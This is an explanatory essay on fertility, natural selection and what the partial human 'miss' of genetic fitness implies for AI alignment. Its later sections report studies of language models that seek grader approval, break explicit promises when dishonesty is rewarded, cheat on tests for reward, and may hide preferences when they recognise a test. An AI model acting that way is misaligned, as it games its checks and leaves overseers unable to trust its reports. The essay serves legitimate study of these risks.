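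The Amish are only partly isolated. The demographer Lyman Stone, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), found that Amish fertility had risen and fallen with the American rate since 2001. Amish farms and businesses have to make money in the same economy as everyone else's, and Stone says most Amish think it acceptable to space births.

### Do these parents want descendants?

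People in these groups have high realised fitness. An Amish woman with six children has about four times as many as the average American woman. It is much less clear that she has them because she wants descendants.

A woman can have six children without consciously aiming to spread her genes, or even wanting six. A couple who like children and believe that contraception is wrong will have a large family whether or not they choose a number. They could end up with six children while wanting children no more than couples who stop at two, because their religion forbids contraception.

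Unmarried women provide a partial test. If Amish women wanted descendants above all, those who never found a husband would often have children anyway, but Stone and Anderson found very few births outside marriage. Average fertility is about 15% lower among all Amish women than among married women, which is roughly how much fertility the community gives up by having children only within marriage. People who keep this rule even when it leaves them childless seem to be following a norm that happens to produce many descendants.

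The Hutterites' history is also evidence against a strong inherited wish for large families. Their genes can't have changed much in the thirty years over which their fertility fell, so a strong inherited wish for ten children should have kept it high. Steven Nolt, who led the 2024 count, suggests that housing may be one reason for the smaller families, because colonies follow a standard building plan and a couple can't simply add a room. If a shortage of bedrooms can deter couples from having a seventh or eighth child, their wish for one is not very strong.

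A lack of alternatives may also explain why members have large families. Young Amish people decide whether to join the church, and about 15% don't. But someone who leaves may have only eight years of schooling and few friends outside the community. The decision also covers faith, work, family and home, so a young woman may stay because she wants to be near her parents and sisters, not because she prefers six children to two.

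These groups clearly have high realised fitness, and they help their populations grow. They probably have the same proximate desire for children as other people, but without the usual stopping point. Their high fertility is little evidence that they explicitly aim to increase their genetic fitness.

The Amish are also a weak test of how human motives work under novel conditions, because they work hard to avoid many of those conditions. The Haredim are a better test because they live mostly in cities, have modern medicine, and could easily get contraceptives.

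### What could a group of 1% become?

A group's size after one generation depends on how many children its members have and how many of those children stay. If women have *c* children on average and a share *p* of the children stay, then, ignoring early deaths and converts, the group multiplies each generation by

*p* × *c*/2.

If each couple has six children and 85% of them stay, the group grows 2.55-fold per generation. This calculation ignores converts, which is reasonable for the Amish, who have gained only 154 in the last 70 or 80 years.

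Suppose such a group is 1% of a population and everyone else, including those who leave the group, has 1.6 children. In the table, the starting population is 100 and only the share who stay in the group varies.

| Share who stay | Group's share after 2 generations | After 4 | After 6 | Total population after 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11% | 59% | 89% | 601 |
| 85% | 9% | 45% | 74% | 372 |
| 70% | 6% | 27% | 50% | 171 |
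| 50% | 3% | 9% | 19% | 61 |
| 30% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 32 |

Over four generations, or a little more than a century, a group that keeps 85% of its young grows from 1% of the population to nearly half, whereas one that keeps half of its young reaches only 9%. In the last row, the group is shrinking, and its share rises only because the rest of the population is shrinking faster.

Falling fertility limits the group's growth just as much. If the group keeps 85% of its children but each woman has three instead of six, it makes up 6% of the population after four generations instead of 45%. To avoid shrinking, a group must keep a third of its children if each woman has six, and two thirds if each has three.

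According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, 18% to 24% of young Amish people used to leave the community, compared with 10% to 15% in recent years. This could be partly because those least suited to Amish life keep leaving and take any inherited dispositions with them. But Amish businesses and new settlements may also have made staying more attractive.

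The Amish are still only about 0.12% of Americans. If they keep doubling every 20 years, they will number half of today's US population in about 170 years. But the latest annual increase was 10,245 people, or only 2.5%. At that rate, they would double every 28 years and take about 240 years to reach the same number. One year's estimate may be off, but a forecast this long depends heavily on small differences in the growth rate.

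Israel will show the effect much sooner, because the Haredim are already a seventh of the population. All Israel News reports an Israel Democracy Institute projection that they will make up 24.4% of the population by 2050. But the Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects that Haredi fertility will fall to 4.3 children per woman. If 85% of children stayed in the community, it would then grow 1.8-fold in a generation instead of 2.8-fold.

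When someone leaves a high-fertility group, the group loses a member, but leaving does not in itself reduce the parents' genetic fitness. An Amish couple whose son moves to Cleveland have still passed on their genes, though they will have fewer grandchildren if he has a family of ordinary American size. The genes of today's Amish will therefore spread even if many of their descendants leave the Amish, but large families will spread only if enough of the children stay or still have large families after leaving.

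### Models that predict a recovery

People from bigger families tend to have more children themselves, and this is true throughout the population, not only in closed religious groups. Several researchers have argued that this tendency must eventually push fertility back up.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the decline and the recovery as one cultural process. Each person gets a preference for a high-fertility or low-fertility way of life from their parents, but can adopt only a way of life they have seen. At the start, 80% would prefer the low-fertility one, but nobody has seen it, so everybody has a large family. When somebody introduces it, it spreads quickly and fertility collapses. The minority who still prefer large families then have most of the children and pass on their preference, so fertility gradually recovers.

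In a second version, people can have several preferences that affect family size, and new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing. Someone who isn't drawn to one of them may be drawn to a later one, and children's preferences often differ from their parents'. Low fertility can then last as long as new ways of life of this kind keep appearing.

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, argue more generally against treating the decline as irreversible. Besides selection for high fertility, they give two reasons it might reverse. It will be hard to keep everybody in a large and unequal population committed to the same small-family norm, and modern life makes growing demands on resources. The second reason has little to do with people's goals. If it is right, people might have larger families again because they had become poorer.

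The United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) project fertility by replacing that assumption with the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*² × *S*, applied to the number of children people have.

They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts in which the variance equals the mean. *S*, which is how many more children the average parent (counted once per child) has than the average person, is then always exactly one. They also set the heritability, *h*², at 0.3, so in a country where fertility has finished declining, it must rise by 0.3 children per generation, whether it starts at one child or three. With 30-year generations, that adds about 0.85 children by the end of the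 century.

The results follow almost directly. In their median projection, European fertility reaches 2.46 by 2100, compared with 1.83 under the UN's method. World fertility is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the world population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

Both assumptions look generous compared with the Dutch data from Tropf and colleagues, which implied a rise of only about 0.06 children per generation, a fifth of what Collins and Page assume. At this slower rate, a country with 1.5 children per woman would need nine or ten generations to reach 2.1, rather than two. The heritability estimate behind the slower rate is probably too low, so the true rate may lie between the two.

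Collins and Page support their view with Danish records. Among people born in 1968–69, the 8.8% who had four or more siblings had produced 15.1% of the cohort's children by the end of 1994. But the cohort was then only about 26. People from large families may start having children earlier, in which case their share would shrink as the others caught up.

They don't claim to know which inherited traits affect fertility. The possibilities they mention are a wish for children, personality, the ability to attract a partner and physiology.

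### Why the recovery might not come

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) give the most direct reply in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They point out that a group can have more children than its neighbours and still have too few to grow. It can also have plenty of children but fail to grow because too many of them leave the group.

In their example, women of the high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters each and women of the low-fertility type have 0.33. A high-fertility mother's daughter has an 80% chance of being the same type, and a low-fertility mother's daughter has a 25% chance of switching to the high type. Although daughters strongly tend to share their mothers' type, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. It would grow if the 80% were 82%.

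This argument is a good objection to inferring growth merely from a correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility. It doesn't yet apply to the Amish, because Amish women have about three daughters each and 85% of those daughters stay Amish, far more than the group needs to grow.

Their other argument is that fertility is also falling within such groups, which is a more serious threat to them. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, and counted how many children women had by age 30. The number fell over time in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between the cohorts of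 the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also dropped, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

The 48 countries are weak evidence about the Amish, because women in poor countries may be going through a decline that the Amish have already resisted for a century. The Hutterites and the Mormons are closer comparisons, and in both groups fertility fell after staying high for decades. People who expect the Amish and Haredim to make up most of the future population have picked those groups partly because their fertility hasn't fallen yet.

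Collins and Richards made an early version of the recovery forecast in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), proposing that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad increase towards levels above replacement. But fertility in high-income countries has since fallen to record lows, according to Kearney and Levine's *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (2026). IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* adds that the decline has been unexpectedly steep even in the Nordic countries.

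This counts against Collins and Page's assumption that no important new change will come along, but it doesn't refute the idea that selection pushes fertility upwards. Even at their rate, fourteen years of selection would add only about 0.15 of a child, and a change in how people live can easily outweigh that. Kearney and Levine favour shifting priorities as the explanation, with people finding more options for a good life without children. That sounds much like the steady supply of new lifestyles in the second model by Kolk and colleagues.

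Collins and Page acknowledge the problem and mention automation and very attractive virtual reality as possible future shocks. One of them, replying to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, called it a fair question whether fertility will rise back above replacement at all.

### Correction by selection

If fertility does recover, and in two hundred years the average woman in rich countries has four children, a biologist would say that the population had adapted to contraception and wealth. That wouldn't show that people had been pursuing genetic fitness all along.

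An antibiotic may kill nearly all the bacteria in a dish, and a few resistant ones may then fill it again, but this regrowth doesn't make the bacteria that died any better suited to the drug. Similarly, the people who first had reliable contraception and chose to have two children, or none, didn't return to larger families, and other people's descendants took their place.

A recovery in fertility would therefore do little to weaken the total-divergence claim about today's people, because that claim is about how human motives responded when conditions changed. Showing that the divergence is only partial requires evidence from those same people, such as the effort infertile couples make to have a child.

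A recovery in fertility wouldn't necessarily produce people who care more about descendants. Selection could instead favour obedience to religious rules, distrust of outsiders or a dislike of planning. If the Amish way of life spread, the change might be almost entirely cultural, and a generation that dropped the rules could go back to two children per woman as quickly as the Hutterites went from ten to five.

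Conditions may also change faster than selection can adapt people to them. Selection takes several generations to favour people who resist one attraction, while contraceptive pills, mass higher education and smartphones all arrived within a single lifetime. If new conditions keep arriving at that rate, human motives may always be adapted to past conditions, even though selection continues.

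## What does a partial miss imply about how badly an AI's goals could go wrong?

People change their surroundings faster than selection can adapt human motives to them, and a capable AI system might likewise change its surroundings faster than training can adapt its goals. The harm would depend on how far those goals were from the ones its developers intended. Writers who agree on nearly all the facts about human reproduction draw different conclusions about that distance, and some use the human case to warn of extinction while others use it to argue for optimism. They measure the miss in different ways, and they disagree about whether lessons from evolution apply to training at all.

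### Three ways to measure a miss

Suppose a health service that used to save 100 lives a year lets an AI system spend its budget. Under the AI, it saves 300 lives a year. The same money could have saved 900, but the system spends part of it on something nobody intended it to value. The result is much better than the old baseline and far short of what was attainable, but neither comparison is enough to tell how much weight the system gives to saving lives. It might care very little about patients and treat them only because it needs healthy taxpayers.

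The same measures give very different results for humans. The first row below uses an estimate by Cannell, the second assumes a couple who have two children and could have raised six, and the third is a rough reading of the evidence from surveys and fertility clinics.

| Yardstick | Comparison | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Success of humans and of a typical great ape species | More than 10,000 times as great |
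| Attainable maximum | Children a couple have and children they could raise | About a third |
| Weight among motives | Wish for a child and other wishes | Often strong before the first child, usually weak after the second |

The best yardstick for an AI depends on whether people can still correct it. If they can, the baseline is a fair test, because they can keep the 300 lives and work on saving the other 600. If the system has taken permanent control, nobody can save the other 600, and the attainable maximum matters much more. The weight of the goal is the most useful yardstick for prediction, since it indicates what the system will do once saving patients stops being useful to it.

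One participant in the online debate divides fitness into two parts, surviving and having children. People in rich countries do the first very well and the second rather badly. An AI that kept only half of its developers' goals could be disastrous, depending on which half it kept.

### Does a large population count as success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell gives extinction a score of 0, a typical great ape species a score of 1, and humans a score of more than 10,000. On this scale the evolution of human intelligence went extremely well, and Cannell thinks an equally good result with AI would exceed most people's hopes. He also argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of some that died out, such as cities built by early relatives of the elephant.

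The lack of ruins from extinct civilizations is weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species has built a city, so the record consists of one species that hasn't died out yet. Cannell himself notes that people could only find themselves in a species that had survived.

TekhneMakre's main objection is that a gene succeeds in selection by becoming more frequent relative to its rivals, not by increasing the size of the population. In a hypothetical example, gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse.

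Some invented numbers illustrate this. While A is rare, its carriers have 2.1 children and everyone else has 2.0, so A spreads through the whole species. Once everyone carries it, the average falls to 1.8 and the species shrinks by a tenth each generation. While B is rare, its carriers have only 1.9 children, so B disappears, although the species would grow, with an average of 2.2 children, if everyone carried it.

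One commenter objects that relative frequency can't be the right measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. Another answers that selection does work like this and has no safeguard against extinction. Cannell replies that groups ruined by such genes lose out to other groups. TekhneMakre accepts that this happens but thinks human minds were shaped almost entirely by selection within species.

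TekhneMakre is right about what selection favours. This also makes relative frequency the better counterpart to an AI's training score, since both determine which changes are kept at each step. Cannell can still argue that people care about the outcome of AI development rather than the training score, and that the outcome of human evolution wasn't extinction.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre raises a more damaging objection, that the size of the human population may be a by-product of power. People developed technology for their own reasons, and the power it gave them produced more copies of human DNA for a while. To learn what people want, we have to look at what they do when they no longer need to serve some other goal first. The objection fits the history of the richest countries, where people had fewer children as they gained more control over their lives.

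An AI could produce the same misleading record. A system that needs its developers' money, computers and goodwill has reason to serve them well whatever it values, so years of good service would be poor evidence of what it would do without that need. Cannell objects that predictions of future failure can't count as evidence of failure, but TekhneMakre predicts failure because people already openly pursue other things at the expense of their genetic fitness.

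Katja Grace, an AI researcher, uses an even broader standard. Natural selection in the widest sense favours anything that tends to exist, including ideas, tools and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Humans may one day spread to other galaxies, so by this standard they could be doing extremely well, even though the urges driving them evolved for life in small bands of foragers.

Grace's critics reply that selection within a species can favour individuals who are driving the whole species to extinction. The Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population, has no term for whether the population continues to exist. They also point out that survival and expansion are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so it is unsurprising that humans pursue them, and an AI with terrible goals would probably pursue them too. Grace's argument gives some reason to expect AI systems to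 be good at continuing to exist, but hardly any to expect them to do what people want.

### Was there ever a single target?

Sotala doubts that evolution missed a target at all, because he thinks it never had a fixed one. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he gives the example of England's peppered moths. Selection favoured pale moths when trees were pale, dark moths when soot had blackened the trees, and pale moths again when the air cleared, because birds ate the moths that stood out. Fitness measured how strongly selection favoured each colour.

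He makes the same point with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, and 60% of their copies of a colour gene are the pale version. After one round of breeding, 67.5% are. Pale copies have left an average of 45 copies each and dark copies 32.5, so the pale version has higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness rather than at pale moths.

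Sotala infers that humans mostly still want the particular things that selection favoured. If developers train an AI towards one constant goal, it should hold to that goal at least as well as people hold to theirs.

A commenter who defends the usual argument accepts that selection pressures change but denies that this matters, because successful tactics also change in reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives a score called a reward. For example, a Go program may learn an opening that beats weak opponents and drop it when the opponents improve. The commenter adds that each colour spread among the moths because it helped them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the target of selection better than any colour does.

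The commenter also distinguishes drives that dictate behaviour, such as breathing, from abstract ones, such as curiosity or the fear of death. Abstract drives can suddenly produce new behaviour. For nearly all of history no one could try to eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox. They were acting on old desires in a way that had only become possible recently, though an outsider might have concluded that humans had acquired a new desire. An AI with abstract drives could change its behaviour just as abruptly.

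Sotala replies that our ancestors would have understood the campaign against smallpox and cheered it on. If an AI's behaviour changed only in ways like that, people would generally be pleased. This is a good reply to the claim that new behaviour must be bad, but it works because the ancestors and the doctors both hated disease, and people dispute whether an AI shares the relevant values with its developers.

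Sotala's premise of a constant goal also fits current practice badly. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* says that after a language model's initial training, developers now mix different reward functions with training on examples. Such a model, like a human, may acquire several motives, each of which helped in some part of its training. Sotala could fairly answer that developers choose this mixture and could choose a simpler one.

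### How much would a good goal get?

Soares expects everyone to accept that humans don't maximize fitness. He also makes a more controversial claim, which people often confuse with the first. He argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be very good. He thinks parents' love for their children doesn't weaken this claim, because the best outcome for a goal often lies at an extreme, where goals that agree in ordinary conditions can favor very different outcomes.

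A small calculation helps to show when he would be right. Let an agent split a budget of 1 between two goals. It spends *x* on goodness, which has a weight of 0.3, and the rest on something its developers never intended, which has a weight of 0.7. If the value of spending is logarithmic, the agent chooses the *x* that maximizes

0.3 ln *x* + 0.7 ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, moving a little money from one goal to the other gains nothing, so 0.3/*x* = 0.7/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.3. Goodness gets 30% of the budget, and if the budget doubles, so does the amount spent on goodness.

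If value is linear, the agent instead maximizes

0.3*x* + 0.7(1 − *x*) = 0.7 − 0.4*x*.

This is highest when *x* is zero, so goodness gets nothing, even though the agent values it as much relative to the other goal as before.

To cover the cases between linear and logarithmic, suppose the value of an extra pound spent on either goal is proportional to 1/*x*^*ρ*, where *x* is now the amount already spent on that goal. Setting *ρ* = 0 gives the linear case, and *ρ* = 1 gives the logarithmic one. The ratio of spending on goodness to spending on the other goal is then (3/7)^(1/*ρ*).

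| *ρ* | Value of an extra pound after spending doubles | Share for goodness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of what it was | 40% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.02% |
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 0 |

The share for goodness ranges from 40% to 0%, even though the weights never change. Knowing that an AI cares about people "to some extent" is therefore of little use unless we also know how quickly its other goals lose their appeal as it gets more of what it wants.

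Developers could test whether an AI is a logarithmic or a linear agent by varying how much of each goal a unit of resources produces, then looking for sudden jumps in its choices. A logarithmic agent always devotes 30% of its resources to goodness. A linear agent devotes nothing to goodness until a unit of resources produces more than 7/3 times as much goodness as progress on the other goal, at which point it switches everything to goodness. The tests would have to cover a wide range of resources, because returns that diminish quickly over small amounts might not diminish in the same way over enormous ones. A system that recognized the test might also hide its preferences.

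The outcome also depends on whether the unintended goal can be fully satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended motives may take few resources to satisfy, and gives the desire for reward as the leading candidate. If 5% of the budget fully satisfies the 0.7 goal, even a linear agent will spend the other 95% on goodness.

But goodness could be the goal that an AI stops pursuing once it has enough. Most couples want about two children and have little desire for a third. An AI that wanted flourishing people in the same way might look after a small, contented population and use everything else for its other purposes. That future could be good compared with the baseline, but it would be dreadful compared with the attainable maximum.

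The two goals may also interfere with each other. Devoting 30% of resources to human welfare does little good if the other 70% goes to factories that make the air unbreathable. Unlike a linear agent, a logarithmic agent has a strong reason to avoid this. Because ln *x* falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, it would give up almost anything to keep a little of each goal.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the first goal is exactly goodness. The human desire for children was never exactly a desire for fitness. As countries grew rich, parents spent more on each child and had fewer of them. A logarithmic agent with a growing budget would also spend more on its children, so the human record fits that case fairly well in spending, but not in number of descendants, which is what selection had favoured. An AI could likewise devote vast resources to something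 that resembles human welfare and get the important part wrong.

### Is training enough like evolution?

Quintin Pope accepts that human values and genetic fitness are almost totally misaligned, but denies that this is any evidence about AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he attributes this misalignment to a peculiarity of evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve but its good behaviour doesn't keep pace.) Genes build a brain with some innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and the brain then learns from experience, so genes don't specify what an adult will want.

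Selection adjusts the genes once a generation, while a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in twenty years. Death then erases everything the brain learned except what it passed on to others. According to Pope, to reproduce humans' partial miss, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards didn't refer to human values, give it billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. Developers of language models instead adjust the system's behaviour directly and repeatedly.

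Pope also argues that ancestral and modern people come from separate training runs, because a child born today learns from scratch in modern conditions. Different training unsurprisingly produced different adults. Pope therefore rejects the usual picture, in which humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then encountered modern conditions.

This explains only part of the change. Romanians nearly doubled their births between 1966 and 1967, when the state took away legal abortion and contraception. The parents of 1967 had grown up before the ban, so the jump didn't come from a new upbringing. The same adults, with the same desires, reproduced at very different rates depending on whether they could legally get abortions and contraception. People fear something quite similar from an AI that gains new options after training.

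Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of training but remains worried. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and hopes they will have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible innate drives, tests them in Pleistocene Africa, and leaves. The drives she gives them correspond to the rewards that programmers choose, and human learning corresponds to AI training, so the story avoids Pope's main objection.

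When Ev returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes on video screens and taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can settle whether she would be pleased, since she is fictional and the storyteller decides exactly what she wants. But she would certainly be surprised, and the programmers of a system that could invent its own technology should expect to be surprised too, even if they had chosen its drives carefully.

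The human case shows that a designer can understand every drive she installs and still fail to foresee what creatures with those drives will want after they transform their world. This conclusion is weaker than Soares's but better supported. The human case doesn't show what proportion of such surprises are catastrophes.

Byrnes also presents the opposing case, which he credits to Pope and Beren Millidge. Knowing what you want is generally easier than knowing how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still be firmly against making one. An AI could therefore learn human preferences about things far beyond its present abilities and be guided by them when its abilities grow. Byrnes replies that this assumes the preferences will survive as the AI forms new concepts and finds new options.

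Byrnes thinks the danger comes when an AI can produce ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on them indefinitely without human help. He wrote in January 2025 that publicly available systems couldn't do this to any significant degree, and that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several famous ones. Mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof, while nothing comparable can check an idea in ethics or military strategy. Still, the situation he warned about is much closer than when he wrote.

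### Does it help that AI knows what people value?

In chapter 4 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again use the human case, with ice cream and condoms as examples. They conclude that training an AI to behave well will probably leave it wanting something strange that was only correlated with good behaviour during training.

One reader objected that selection could not have attached a desire to genetic fitness, because no human brain contained the concept until very recently, but that developers do have something to attach a language model's motives to, because the model learns about human values from an enormous quantity of text before they start to shape its behaviour. A commenter on Byrnes's review similarly argued that models learn from millions of personal stories, court rulings and works of philosophy, which give far more detail about human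 wishes than a handful of innate drives give about fitness.

The immediate reply was that knowing about genetic fitness doesn't stop anyone from wanting ice cream, and that an AI could understand human values perfectly without caring about them. The reader agreed, but had been claiming that if people had had the concept of fitness all along, selection could have made them want fitness itself, and they would then have chosen their food by working out which foods increased it.

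The reader's objection seems strong against one explanation of the human miss. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains the miss partly by arguing that the abstract goal of genetic fitness was useless to creatures who knew so little. That obstacle is much smaller for a language model, but this doesn't guarantee that training will motivate the model by human values. A model that understands human values also understands a good deal about how developers score its answers, and training could attach its motives to that concept instead.

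### One powerful agent or many?

Cannell judges evolution by the species rather than the individual, and his optimism about AI likewise applies to populations. He thinks a varied population of AI systems would be safer than a single one because they wouldn't all fail in the same direction.

Cannell tests the idea by imagining that one medieval person gained magical powers and took over the world. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. If the person stands for an AI, he accepts that the remaining 10% to 50% is a high risk of doom. So even the most favourable reading of the human record offers little reassurance about a single AI that gains control of everything, though Cannell considers that scenario unlikely.

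The benefit of numbers also depends on how different the agents are. If each of *n* agents misses the intended goal by a random amount with variance *σ*², and the misses have a correlation of *r* with one another, the variance of their average miss is

*σ*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If 100 agents err independently, the variance of their average error is 1% of the variance for one agent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is still about 90%. A million copies of the same model share the same training and probably many of the same faults, so they may offer little more protection than one. Averaging also can't remove a fault that they all share, just as the choices of millions of couples in rich countries who stop at one or two children don't cancel each other out.

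Some optimists hope that living among people and other AIs will itself make AI systems decent, since humans became kind and fair partly by living among others who rewarded trustworthiness. Soares calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human kindness comes from. At the least, the pressure to be trustworthy would weaken if one system became so powerful that it no longer needed anyone's trust.

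Developers have a large advantage over both evolution and Ev because they can watch a system and correct it. Selection can respond to low fertility only over generations, whereas a developer can retrain a model within weeks. Byrnes accepts that continuous supervision makes a considerable difference, but doubts that people will keep supervising closely once AI systems can work much faster without them. Developers also have to notice a problem before they can correct it, which is harder if the system has learned to behave well whenever it expects someone to check.

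### What trained systems do

Experiments on AI can test some of these claims without any analogy. In the best-known example of misgeneralization in a trained system, a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. It was still competent, but it pursued something that had only coincided with success, much as humans do when they use contraception.

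Researchers increasingly worry about a different outcome for language models, in which a model may learn to seek a high score from its grader, the automated process that judges its answers during training. Such a reward-seeker resembles a person who explicitly aims for fitness, which hardly any humans do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the evolutionary term for a wider class of AI systems with similar motives, and argues that they carry different risks.

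The comparison with humans is incomplete because evolution has no intentions. Human goals can only be compared with the criterion that selected them. AI training involves three things that can differ: what the developers want, what the grader rewards, and what the model ends up pursuing. A model that perfectly pursued what the grader rewards would have no miss by the evolutionary standard, but it could still be dangerous if the grader rewarded the wrong thing. A partial miss could even be an improvement, if the model learned to be honest although the grader sometimes rewarded lies.

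Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark and colleagues, describes a way to distinguish them. The researchers further trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in its instructions or recognize a test.

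They then compared copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in training on a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was nearly always honest when it believed honesty would benefit it and nearly always dishonest when it believed the opposite. It would have scored very well on an honesty test that covered only the first situation.

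On 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their responses to other parties' preferences changed comparatively little, which suggests that training hadn't simply made them more suggestible. The researchers also measured a model that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

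The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the product that OpenAI's customers used. The trend was also stronger on some tests than others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or o3's training may have been unusual in some way.

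Theory offers some reason to think that variety in training encourages reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare. Because asking what the grader wants helps in every kind of task, training reinforces it more widely than habits that work in only one, and with enough variety it comes to dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

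If this is right, the human case may be a poor guide to how an AI's goals might miss their target. Wanting fitness itself would have been useful in every situation our ancestors faced, but they lacked the concept and much of the knowledge needed to act on it. A language model is trained on text about graders and can reason about them, so it may be more likely than a human to aim at the criterion that shaped it, and less likely to end up with many separate desires.

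The mathematics of selection applies to AI training, whether or not the broader analogy with evolution holds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to training. In its simplest experiment, the reward depends only on an action's quality, and the researchers add a trait that correlates with quality. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and rarer when it is negative, and the equation tracks the change very closely. If no action displays the trait, it can't spread. So training can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward, just as selection can spread a gene that makes people more likely to forget to take the contraceptive pill.

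Good traits can presumably spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in health, science and education that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction. The models also improved on most of the tests they were given outside the training situations, which is evidence against the view that good behaviour always breaks down in new conditions. However, a model might do better on such tests because it now cares about the truth or because it is better at guessing that graders reward truthfulness. Højmark's method could help distinguish these explanations by teaching the improved models that their grader prefers a convenient lie and checking whether they still tell the truth.
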